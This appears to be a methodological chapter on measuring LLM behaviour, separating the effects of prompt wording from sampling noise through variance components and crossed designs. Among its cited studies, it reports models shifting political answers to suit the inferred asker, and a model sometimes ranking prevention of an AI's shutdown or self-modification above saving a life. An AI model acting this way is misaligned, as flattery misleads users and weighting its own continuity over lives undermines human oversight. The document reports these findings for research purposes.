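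Even with full control over the sampling noise, reusing it becomes less informative once the two texts differ. In one test, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated everything after that sentence with the same noise. The stories matched for another sentence and a half before they diverged. Lyra's story ends in regret, while Maeve gets her lost love back. Only the first difference is clear evidence of the name's effect. The noise and the rest of the text were the same up to that point, so the new name must have changed the probabilities. After that, the stored noise for each position is applied to a different sentence, and one extra word changes which noise is applied to every later word. Finding out whether the name Maeve makes happy endings more likely would take many stories under each name.

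McNichols and colleagues try to keep a revised essay closer to the original by inferring noise from the original and multiplying it by an adjustable factor. A larger factor gives that noise more weight relative to the model's new logits. This is useful for teaching, but an investigator who did it would underestimate the edit's influence.

The result of a replay also depends on the sampler, as Ravfogel and colleagues noted. Suppose the accounts agent reports with probability 0.4, stays silent with probability 0.3 and asks a colleague with probability 0.3, and that an edit to the prompt changes these to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of silence grows by the largest factor, so with the Gumbel-max sampler every silent run stays silent on replay. Another common sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a single random number and picks the option it falls on. Silence covers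 the stretch from 0.4 to 0.7 before the edit and from 0.1 to 0.6 after it. The silent runs that drew a number between 0.6 and 0.7, a third of the total, therefore ask a colleague on replay.

Both samplers give the same rates before and after the edit, including the rise in silence from 30% to 50%, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them. But whether Tuesday's silent run would have ended with a question to a colleague under the edited prompt depends on a few lines of sampling code as well as on the weights.

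## How can the effect of wording be separated from sampling?

Running one prompt many times measures how much its answers vary. To also measure the effect of wording, an investigator needs to run several versions of the question several times each. If the study includes more than one model, each model gets the same versions, which statisticians call a crossed design.

Suppose the question is whether a company should report a certain payment, and the investigator records a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The prompt population is every reasonable way of asking this. Let p(w) be the probability of a yes for wording w. If the investigator draws a wording at random and runs it once, the law of total variance splits the variance of the answer into two parts:

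Var(answer) = average of p(w)(1 − p(w)) + variance of p(w)

The first part is the within-prompt variance and the second is the between-prompt variance, which may or may not count as noise. They correspond to Wang's prediction noise and data noise, with wordings in place of test questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the same law to divide up benchmark scores.

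The investigator should also shuffle the order of the runs. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model between one wording and the next, the update will look like an effect of wording.

### Three policies that say yes half the time

Consider three policies that all answer yes to half of all requests:

| Policy | Probability of a yes | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Two runs of one wording agree |
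|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 0.5 on every wording | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 on half the wordings, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 80/20 | 0.8 on half the wordings, 0.2 on the rest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 68% |

The two variances add up to 0.25 in every row because a yes/no answer with an overall rate of one half always has a variance of 0.25.

An investigator who draws a new wording for every run can't tell these policies apart, because each answer is an independent fifty-fifty draw under all three. Adding more wordings doesn't help. With one run per wording, the investigator can distinguish the policies only by knowing in advance which feature of the wording matters, such as politeness, and comparing the answers with and without it.

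Running each wording twice is enough to separate the effect of wording from sampling. The probability that two runs of the same wording disagree is twice the within-prompt variance, which gives the last column of the table.

A user who doubts an answer from the coin-flip policy can ask again and may well get the opposite answer. With the all-or-nothing policy, asking again in the same words always gives the same answer, but rephrasing the question changes it half the time. An auditor who tested the all-or-nothing policy with only one wording would report that it always says yes, or that it never does.

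Measuring the two variances in separate experiments can distort the comparison. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise from ten runs of one standard wording and the effect of wording from 30 variants at temperature zero. As in Miller's examples, greedy decoding can inflate the variance between prompts. On a one-token yes/no question, it would turn the 80/20 policy into the all-or-nothing policy and raise the between-prompt variance from 0.09 to 0.25. It would also turn a policy with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 into the all-or-nothing policy, even though wording makes almost no difference to that policy at temperature 1. The size of the distortion in the cultural study depends on how close the leading answers were. A crossed design avoids this problem by using the same temperature throughout.

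### Correcting for a limited number of runs

As Wang found with test questions, luck makes the observed shares of yes answers differ more than the true probabilities do. With m runs per wording,

expected variance of the observed shares = between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / m

For the coin-flip policy and five runs per wording, this gives a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, or a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. About three wordings in eight would get at most one yes or at least four yeses. Someone reading these results could easily conclude that the model is very sensitive to phrasing, even though phrasing has no effect.

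Wang's method of subtracting the expected contribution of luck also works here. If a wording gets an observed share r of yes answers over m runs, then r(1 − r)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance in that share. Suppose four wordings get 8, 9, 2 and 3 yes answers in ten runs each. The variance of the four shares is 0.123. Subtracting the average estimated sampling variance, 0.017, leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.106, or a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. The correction is small here because the wordings differ so much. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same kind of correction for the spread of ability between models, because noisy estimates of ability are also more spread out than the true values.

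When wording has little effect, the subtraction often gives a negative number. Analysts usually replace it with zero, but a zero only means that the effect was too small for the design to detect. Reading p(w) from token probabilities, where possible, makes the subtraction unnecessary.

### More wordings or more runs

Suppose the investigator wants the overall rate of yes answers across the prompt population. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use for test questions also works for V randomly drawn wordings with m runs of each, and gives the estimate a variance of

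between-prompt variance / V + within-prompt variance / (V × m)

For the 80/20 policy and a budget of 1,000 runs, the standard errors are:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.044 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

With a single wording, the investigator would find a rate close to 0.80 or 0.20. The usual interval for 1,000 runs would extend only about 2.5 points either side, so the true average of 0.50 would be far outside it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, accordingly treats variance from phrasing as outside the scope of any audit that uses one prompt.

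Running 1,000 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling. Running 500 wordings twice each makes that separation possible and barely increases the standard error.

Writing and checking hundreds of paraphrases takes work, however. If preparing one wording takes as much effort as c runs, the most efficient number of runs per wording is √(c × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance). For the 80/20 policy, that is about 13 runs when c is 100. The 50-by-20 design, which uses 20 runs per wording, is the most efficient when c is 225.

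For the coin-flip policy, every row of the table would have a standard error of 0.016, because there is no between-prompt variance to reduce. The investigator doesn't know in advance which kind of policy the model has, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot study and using them to plan the main study.

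Zhou and colleagues' warning about treating repeated runs as independent also applies here. In the 50-by-20 design, doing so would give a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.044. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this error pseudoreplication and recommends multilevel models or other methods that allow for clusters. Lin also asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, which is the between-prompt share of the total variance. For the 80/20 policy, this correlation is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so 1,000 runs spread over 50 wordings contain about as much information as 128 independent answers.

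### Comparing several models

With several models, the usual tool is a random-effects model, which writes each answer as a sum:

answer = overall mean + model effect + wording effect + model-by-wording interaction + residual

The analysis treats the wording effects as draws from a distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution, rather than estimating a separate number for each wording. It does the same for the other terms, and the resulting variances are called variance components.

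The interaction captures how differently the models respond to the same change of wording. Suppose model X says yes with probability 0.8 to a blunt question and 0.2 to a polite one. If model Y does the same, all of the between-prompt variance is a shared wording effect. If Y instead says yes with probability 0.2 to the blunt question and 0.8 to the polite one, the variance is all interaction. Both models still average 0.5, but X says yes far more often than Y to the blunt question and far less often to the polite one. Each model has a between-prompt variance of 0.09 in both cases, so studying X alone would not show which case applies.

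Estimating the interaction between model and wording requires repeated runs. With only one run per combination, an unusual effect of a wording on a model cannot be distinguished from sampling randomness. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about models and test questions in its chapter, and recommends combining the interaction and the residual into a single term when a study has no repeats.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, builds on these components. It distinguishes the thing being measured, here the model, from the conditions of measurement, called facets, such as wordings, test questions and graders. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict how precise a different measurement design would be. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026)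 applies this method, treating the instrument used to elicit a preference as a facet.

For a study that ranks models on V shared wordings with m runs of each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / V + residual variance / (V × m))

Suppose the model variance is 0.02, the interaction variance 0.06 and the residual variance 0.16, and each model gets 50 runs. If all 50 use one wording, G is 0.24, and unlimited runs of that wording would only raise it to 0.25. Spreading the 50 runs over ten wordings raises G to 0.68.

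The formula omits the shared wording effect because it shifts all the models' scores together and does not change their ranking. The effect does matter for a claim about the level of a score, such as "this model answers yes half the time". For such a claim, the analyst adds the wording variance divided by V to the error.

G can be low even when the models behave consistently. If every model in the study had nearly the same average rate, the model variance would be close to zero and so would G, even if the investigator knew each rate to within a tenth of a point. G measures how well a study distinguishes these particular models, so adding one very unusual model can raise it without any change in the others.

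### A few chosen wordings are not all wordings

Before calculating a margin of error, the analyst must decide whether the wordings in the study are the whole prompt population or a sample from it. If a product only ever uses ten fixed prompts, those ten are the population. The analyst can then treat wording as a fixed factor, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs. But if users will phrase the question in their own ways, the ten wordings are a sample, and the analyst should treat wording as a random factor.

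A common mistake is to calculate the margin of error for a fixed set of wordings and then use it to support a claim about wordings in general. With ten wordings of 100 runs each, the standard error for the 80/20 policy is 0.013 for the average over those ten wordings and 0.096 for the average over the population of wordings. Using the first figure for the second average makes the estimate look more than seven times as precise as it is.

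Messing showed a similar problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three language models judged 4,676 of these matches in place of the human voters, each using five versions of the judging prompt. A 95% interval calculated from one judge and one prompt should contain the average over all fifteen combinations 95% of the time. Intervals from 100 matches came reasonably close to that rate, but with 2,000 matches the rate fell to 78%. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, but Messing wanted to estimate the average over all fifteen combinations.

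A few wordings chosen for convenience are not a random sample, even if a statistics program treats wording as a random effect. Ten variants by one author may share a vocabulary and level of formality that differ from those of users' own questions. For this reason, Messing requires the variants to be interchangeable, including in the answer format they specify.

One variant in Messing's study, which used the multiple-choice exam MMLU, broke this requirement. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. With this variant excluded, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the final score. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Excluding it makes sense for measuring what the models know, but someone whose users often forget to ask for a letter, and whose software then marks the answer wrong,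 would want to include it. It is best to decide which variants to include before looking at the results, because dropping an outlying variant afterwards will nearly always make a model look more stable.

Using only a few wordings also gives a poor estimate of the between-prompt variance. If the wording effects are normally distributed and each wording has many runs, the 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five wordings, and from 0.84 to 1.25 times with fifty.

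*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a generalizability analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks, under four scaffolds (the software around a model that organises its work). G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is wide enough to be compatible with either no lasting safety differences between the models or a fairly dependable ranking. More than half of the random variance came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often ranked differently on another. With eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G would be 0.51. If the benchmarks cause most of the error, as these figures suggest, tripling the number of benchmarks would be enough for nearly all of that improvement. The projection uses the same imprecise estimates, so it is only a rough guide.

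### Why published shares of variance differ

Researchers often summarise a variance analysis as percentages, such as the share of variance due to the prompt. These percentages differ widely across four studies from 2026, mostly because the studies measure different things.

In an experiment from January 2026, twelve models listed uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten prompts. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, which produced 12,000 lists of ideas. The choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the choice of model explained 40.9%, and repeated runs of the same prompt explained 10.6%. For the number of ideas in each list, the choice of prompt explained only 4.2%, the choice of model 51.3%, and repeated runs 33.7%.

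The 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because five of the ten prompts changed the approach to the task. They added a worked example, a push to think across different fields, a warning against generic ideas, a request to think step by step, or the statement that the model is the most creative person on the planet. Three other prompts changed the phrasing, the order of the text or the spelling. The variance in average originality scores among those three and the baseline is less than a fifth of the variance among all ten. Even that may overstate the effect of paraphrase, because the versions with new phrasing and a new order also put extra stress on inventive ideas. The version full of spelling mistakes scored 3.48, against 3.49 for the baseline.

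The 4.2% share for the number of ideas is also easy to misread as a small effect. The "most creative person" prompt reduced the average list from about 58 ideas to 20, and the lists got shorter in all twelve models. The share is small because the models differ so much in how many ideas they list. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas, while the other ten averaged between 11 and 48. Leaving out those two models would probably raise the prompt's share a great deal, even though the other ten would respond to prompts in the same way.

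In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for differences between models beyond a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Ten open-weights models rated more than 100,000 English words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, funny or morally charged a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1, producing 74.9 million ratings. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from words that all the models tended to rate high or low, and 16.9% came from the interaction between model and word. The rest was overall bias and residual noise.

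Kriegmair and Wulff call the 16.9% share individuality. It ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. Sampling noise can't explain this share, because when they simulated data with no interaction and fitted the same model, the spurious interaction share stayed below 0.033%.

The study varied the words being rated but kept the same prompt text for each scale. If a model reacted to the instructions in its own way, and more strongly for some words than others, that reaction is part of the 16.9%. One possible example is the scale for how exciting a word is, where the prompt used 1 for "excited" and 9 for "calm". A model that sometimes read the scale backwards would give "explosion" a high number and "pillow" a low one, and the analysis would count this as the model's own view of those words. This scale had the second-highest interaction share, at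 22.6%. A second prompt with the numbers reversed would show whether misreadings contributed.

Kriegmair and Wulff have some evidence that the differences are not just reactions to one prompt. They predicted a model's word-by-word deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other thirteen. On average, these predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance, depending on the model, as predictions from other models' deviations. The scales used different instructions, so a quirk specific to one prompt would not produce this pattern, though a general tendency to misread rating instructions might.

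*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined what drives the tone of answers about brands. The study collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages from three providers, and an automatic classifier scored each one as negative, neutral or positive. The language of the question explained 26.5% of the variance, the brand 1.5% and the prompt 1.1%. Leaving out the English answers reduced the share for language to 5.1%, while leaving out any other single language hardly changed it.

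Of the 668 negative scores, 591 were for English answers. Those answers may have been more negative, but the classifier may also have been at fault. It was trained to judge the sentiment of tweets, and English was the only one of the study's eight languages in its training data. Żatuchin concludes that the data can't separate these explanations. As with the faulty MMLU prompt, a single level of one factor, here English, accounted for most of the result.

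A factor's share of the variance can rise even when its effect shrinks. Without English, the share for brand rose from 1.5% to 2.2% although the brand variance fell by 47%, because the total variance fell by even more.

The remaining 69% of the variance in Żatuchin's full data combines the variation between repeated runs with all the interactions, because the analysis didn't model interactions separately. It therefore doesn't measure sampling noise alone. The prompts were different tasks, such as describing a brand or saying whether to recommend it, so the 1.1% doesn't measure the effect of paraphrase. Since 92% of the scores were exactly zero, the percentages also depend heavily on a small number of answers. An earlier version of the paper used some of this data to advise on dividing a budget between prompts and repeats. Żatuchin withdrew that advice, partly because it extrapolated from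 only three repeated prompts and gave no margins of error.

Messing's percentages are on a different scale because they divide up the variance of a final average rather than of single answers. In a test of model safety, differences between the language models acting as judges accounted for 43.8% of that variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

| Study and outcome | What varied as "prompt" | Share due to prompt | Variance of |
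|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity experiment, originality | Ten prompts, half with a different approach | 36.4% | One list of ideas |
| Creativity experiment, number of ideas | The same ten prompts | 4.2% | One list of ideas |
| Kriegmair and Wulff, word ratings | Nothing within a scale | Not estimated | One rating |
| Żatuchin, tone of brand answers | Fifteen different tasks | 1.1% | One answer |
| Messing, safety | Wording | Under 0.5% | Final average |
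| Messing, MMLU | Four wordings | 2.7% | Final average |

For the same 80/20 policy, the share of variance due to wording depends heavily on the last column. Wording accounts for 36% of the variance of a single answer. It accounts for 92% of the variance of an average over 50 wordings with 20 runs each, because averaging the repeated runs removes most of the sampling noise. For an average over 1,000 runs of one wording, the share is 99.8%.

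Messing's low figure for safety means that more wordings would have made the final score only slightly more precise. It does not show how often a change of wording would alter an individual answer. To answer that question, a reader needs the variance components in their original units and the number of wordings, runs and judges. The reader can then work out wording's share of the variance for a single answer or predict the precision of a different design.

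## When does variation across prompts belong to the policy?

Suppose a policy answers yes to a blunt question 80% of the time and to a polite one 20% of the time. The 60-point gap belongs to the policy, because the weights and the prompt determine both rates before any output is sampled.

Wording becomes a source of noise only when an investigator samples wordings from a prompt population and averages over them, because the average then depends on which wordings were sampled. Whether a wording effect counts as noise therefore depends on the claim. Suppose half of all users are blunt and half are polite. A difference in how often the model says yes to the two groups is a nuisance to average out if the claim is that the model says yes to half of its users, but it is the main result if the claim is that the model says yes less often to polite users.

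### What a change of wording changes

Attributing a wording effect to the policy doesn't explain what the policy is responding to. Some edits change the substance of the prompt. For example, if the accounts agent's prompt says that the finance director approved the payment, a lower reporting rate may be reasonable.

Other edits keep the question but add a cue about who is asking or how they will use the answer. Whether the answer should change is often debatable. A doctor and a child may need different explanations of what a drug does, but the facts should presumably be the same.

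Other edits change only incidental features, such as the order of the options, the spacing or the punctuation. A change of answer is hard to defend in these cases.

A non-semantic control, which changes only incidental features of the prompt, helps to tell these effects apart. If the edit under study shifts the answers no more than the control does, its content isn't needed to explain the shift. The medical study described earlier used harmless paraphrases in a similar way.

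If a cue works through its content, the investigator should also be able to predict which way the answers will move. A consistent direction is not enough to show that the content is responsible, because incidental features can also move answers consistently. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first. The portfolio experiment detected this preference by swapping the options.

The last check is to repeat the experiment with new wordings. "The finance director approved this payment" might lower the reporting rate because of the approval or because of the sentence's particular wording. The investigator can write ten new pairs of prompts, with an approval in one prompt of each pair and not the other, and word the approval differently each time. If approval made no difference and each pair was equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the predicted direction about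 once in a thousand times.

An effect that fails these tests is still part of the policy, but if it appears with only one wording of the prompt, we have little reason to expect the same behaviour when users phrase things differently.

### Ambiguous questions

Clarifying a question can turn within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance. Suppose a user asks, "Does this payment have to be reported?" without specifying to whom, and the model answers yes in 50% of runs. If the user adds "to the tax office", the model answers yes in 95% of runs, and if the user adds "to the police", it answers yes in 5%.

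| Prompts | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vague question | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The two clarified questions, equally weighted | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

An investigator who used only the vague question would conclude that the model is nearly indifferent, while one who used only the clarified questions would find firm answers that depend heavily on wording. Both would be right about the prompts they used, even though 81% of the variance shifts from sampling randomness to differences between prompts when the question is clarified.

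The totals match because the vague question's rate is exactly the average of the two clarified rates. The rates don't have to be related this way, since the network computes new logits for each prompt. If the vague question got a yes 80% of the time, the answers would match a mixture in which the tax reading was five times as common as the police reading. If it got a yes 98% of the time, no mixture of the two readings could explain that rate, and the investigator would have to look for a third reading or some other effect of the added words.

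Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a method. A language model writes several clarifications of a question, and the model under study answers each clarified version repeatedly. The uncertainty in the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; clarification) + average of H(answer | clarification)

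H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. Mutual information corresponds to the between-prompt variance, and the entropy that remains within the clarifications corresponds to the within-prompt variance. In the payment example, the pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.71 bits come from the difference between the clarifications and 0.29 bits remain within them.

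Hou and colleagues tested whether the first part could identify ambiguous questions. They used GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels questions as ambiguous or clear. Given one question of each kind, the method scored the ambiguous one higher 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the best baseline and 50% for guessing. With the dataset's own clarifications, the figure rose to 90%, which suggests that the method's main weakness was the clarifications the language model wrote.

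Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that answers are a poor guide to ambiguity. Two clarifications with the same meaning can get different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Two different readings can also get the same answer, as when the world's tallest building may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They therefore group the clarifications by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups without generating answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method picked out the ambiguous input 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the answer-based approach, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

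This is a sensible way to measure whether a question is ambiguous, but studying the policy still requires looking at the answers. If a policy's answers always follow the tax reading, they will be consistent however ambiguous the question is. Grouping by meaning is a useful first step because it separates prompts that clarify a question from prompts that only rephrase it.

Researchers who skip this step can easily misread each other's results. Hou and colleagues call the between-prompt part "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning that it comes from the question and that no better model could remove it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, call the between-prompt part "epistemic", meaning that it reflects a shortcoming of the model. The formulas have the same form, but Cox and colleagues vary paraphrases, such as asking who followed or who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime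 minister. Ambiguity can't explain why a model would answer those two questions differently. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) avoids the two labels by treating ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding as separate sources.

Cox and colleagues average a model's answers over paraphrases of a question and call the result the model's true distribution for the question's meaning. They assume that all paraphrases are equally likely, which amounts to choosing a population of prompts. For the 80/20 policy, equal weights give an average of 0.50. If 90% of users were blunt, the average would be 0.74. Neither figure is truer, because they describe different populations of users.

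### Cues about the asker and the task

Tests of political bias usually put survey questions to a model without saying who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether this removes the asker's influence on the answers. In April 2026 they gave six models the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. Some prompts began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

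When the prompt didn't mention an asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. The sentence about a conservative asker reduced that share to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. A matching sentence about a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

Sampling noise was much smaller than the effect of the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel measured each answer's distance from Democrats' answers on a scale from 0 to 1 (a normalised Wasserstein distance). The conservative asker raised this distance by 0.15 on average. When they ran the same prompts four times at temperature 1, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.021, and in most cases the answer did not change. Answers to the conservative asker varied the most, but their standard deviation still averaged only 0.034. These figures are for single questions, and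 averaging over 500 questions shrinks the noise much further.

They also ran controls with other askers. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the share of answers closer to Democrats' by at most 5 points, so an extra sentence alone does not explain the result. For the 30 most partisan questions, they tried askers with no stated politics, including "an ordinary American answering a survey". The table shows the average distance from Democrats' answers.

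| Model | No asker named | Ordinary American | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The ordinary American asker increased the distance by only 0.035 on average, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. GPT-5 accounts for most of the 0.035 average, with an increase of 0.14. With only 30 questions, some of this may be noise, but it suggests that an asker who is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another.

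As expected, all six models' answers moved to the right when the asker was conservative. The evidence that they moved to the left for the progressive asker is weaker. On the 500 questions, the progressive asker reduced the average distance from Democrats' answers by about 0.01 in the first run, and this reduction disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs. The models' answers were already close to Democrats', so they had little room to move. The paper's headline figure, that the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left, is fragile because its denominator is close to zero.

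It is less clear whether the sentence acts as a cue about the asker or changes the question. A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this doesn't fully explain the shift, partly because the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right. But that would also happen if every model simply gave typical conservative answers, since the models furthest to the left would have the furthest to move. Their better evidence comes from a version in which the asker is a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That is hard to read as an instruction to play a role, but it still moved answers in the same direction, though by less.

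Either way, the shift belongs to the policy. These models lean left when they answer survey questions from an unnamed asker, but not when the asker is a conservative Republican.

A model's answer can depend as much on the task around a question as on who asks it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models made these choices either in answer to a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons.

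All five models favoured the Global South more than their own average when writing a video script, and less than their average when asked the question without a context. The question alone is therefore one more context rather than a baseline for the others.

These contexts change the task as well as the setting. A model writing a Reddit post might choose the country it predicts a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

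### Changes that should not matter

Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of context with two controls, using only Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%).

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference, so the temperature result is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. The paraphrase result is also weak evidence, because 30 independent tests would produce three or more false positives nearly one time in five. The percentages also measure how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. Other paraphrases can have large effects. In the portfolio experiment described earlier, presenting the same choice as a compact list made Llama 3.1 8B almost indifferent to risk.

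In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared kinds of prompt edits by how much they spread out a model's answers. They had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys in the role of people with particular demographics. With a fixed prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. They then varied the prompt at random between runs and measured the increase in entropy, which can be at most 1.61 nats with five options.

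| Change | Increase in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Order of options, phrasing and position of the persona description | 0.417 |
| Temperature raised to 1.5 | 0.069 |
| Spacing, punctuation and opening phrase | 0.003 |

Jang and colleagues call the changes in the first row semantic, but reordering the options or moving the persona description doesn't change what the question means. Much of the 0.417 may therefore come from incidental features. Phrasing can certainly matter, though. In the researchers' separate test on open-ended survey tasks, which have no options to reorder, rephrasing alone raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats across four open models, compared with 0.01 for edits to spacing and similar details. But those were different tasks and models, so the result doesn't show how much phrasing contributed to the 0.417.

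Changes to spacing and punctuation alone are too weak a control. An edit can have a hundred times the effect of an extra space, and that effect can still come entirely from reordering the options. A good control also includes reordering where the format allows it.

The entropy in the first row is calculated from the pooled answers to 36 versions of the prompt, so its increase doesn't mean that the answers to any one version became more random. Much like the all-or-nothing policy, a policy that gave one fixed answer to each version would produce the same kind of increase if the answers differed between versions.

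This variation also carried useful information. Jang and colleagues calculated the share of answers that would have to change to match those of real survey respondents. Varying the prompt lowered this share from 46% to 36%. It also raised the correlation, across questions, between the difference separating Democratic and Republican personas and the real difference from 0.57 to 0.68. Pure noise would have blurred the difference between the two groups. Researchers using the fixed prompt would have missed answers that the same policy gives to an equivalent question.

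### Is any tendency stable?

One might object that if every wording effect belongs to the policy, a model has no stable tendencies at all. Endlessly many prompts are possible, and each has its own distribution of answers, so a claim about the model's tendencies would hold only for the exact prompt tested. Trhlik and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that a model's preferences are well defined only in the context of the measurement.

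One reply is that stability is always relative to a stated range of prompts. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, yet nobody calls its solubility unstable. Similarly, a model can have a stable tendency over one range of prompts and lack it over a wider one.

A second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues supports this reply better than it supports their own conclusion. The five models chose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50, which included saving lives, gaining or owing money, and preventing an AI from being shut down. The researchers used these choices to score every outcome in each of the five contexts. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order of the outcomes was stable across contexts.

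More specific claims were less stable across contexts. On average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied between contexts, by a factor of about 2.5 for the median pair. This factor is the ratio of the largest of five estimates to the smallest, so estimation error accounts for some of it. All these claims were tested on the same range of prompts, so an investigator who calls a claim stable has to state the claim as precisely as the range.

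A claim that holds across many prompts can still fail when the range of prompts is widened. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete and used its choices to score each task. They did this with the model's default assistant persona and with prompts that assigned other personas. The default assistant's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with those of an "evil" persona, so the assistant's preferences are little help in predicting the evil persona's choices.

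However, the personas had something in common. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the assistant's scores. When they applied it to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions correlated weakly (0.24) with that persona's own scores. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have shown a correlation no higher than −0.15.

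The researchers also used the probe to change the model's choices, by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. On average across six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 95% of the time under the strongest push in its favour. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that represents preferences, even where their preferences differ.

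This shared mechanism may be stable over a wider range of prompts than any ranking of tasks, but the evidence is limited. Steering did not work the same way on the other model Gilg and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.5 122B. The probe also failed to transfer between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, although fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the policy. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

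A consistent response to a cue can itself be a stable tendency. All six models in the political study moved to the right when the asker was a conservative Republican, even though the claim that they lean left fails once the range of prompts includes conservative askers. Similarly, the accounts agent reports less often when the finance director has approved the payment. If this holds across many different wordings, it describes the agent better than any single reporting rate.

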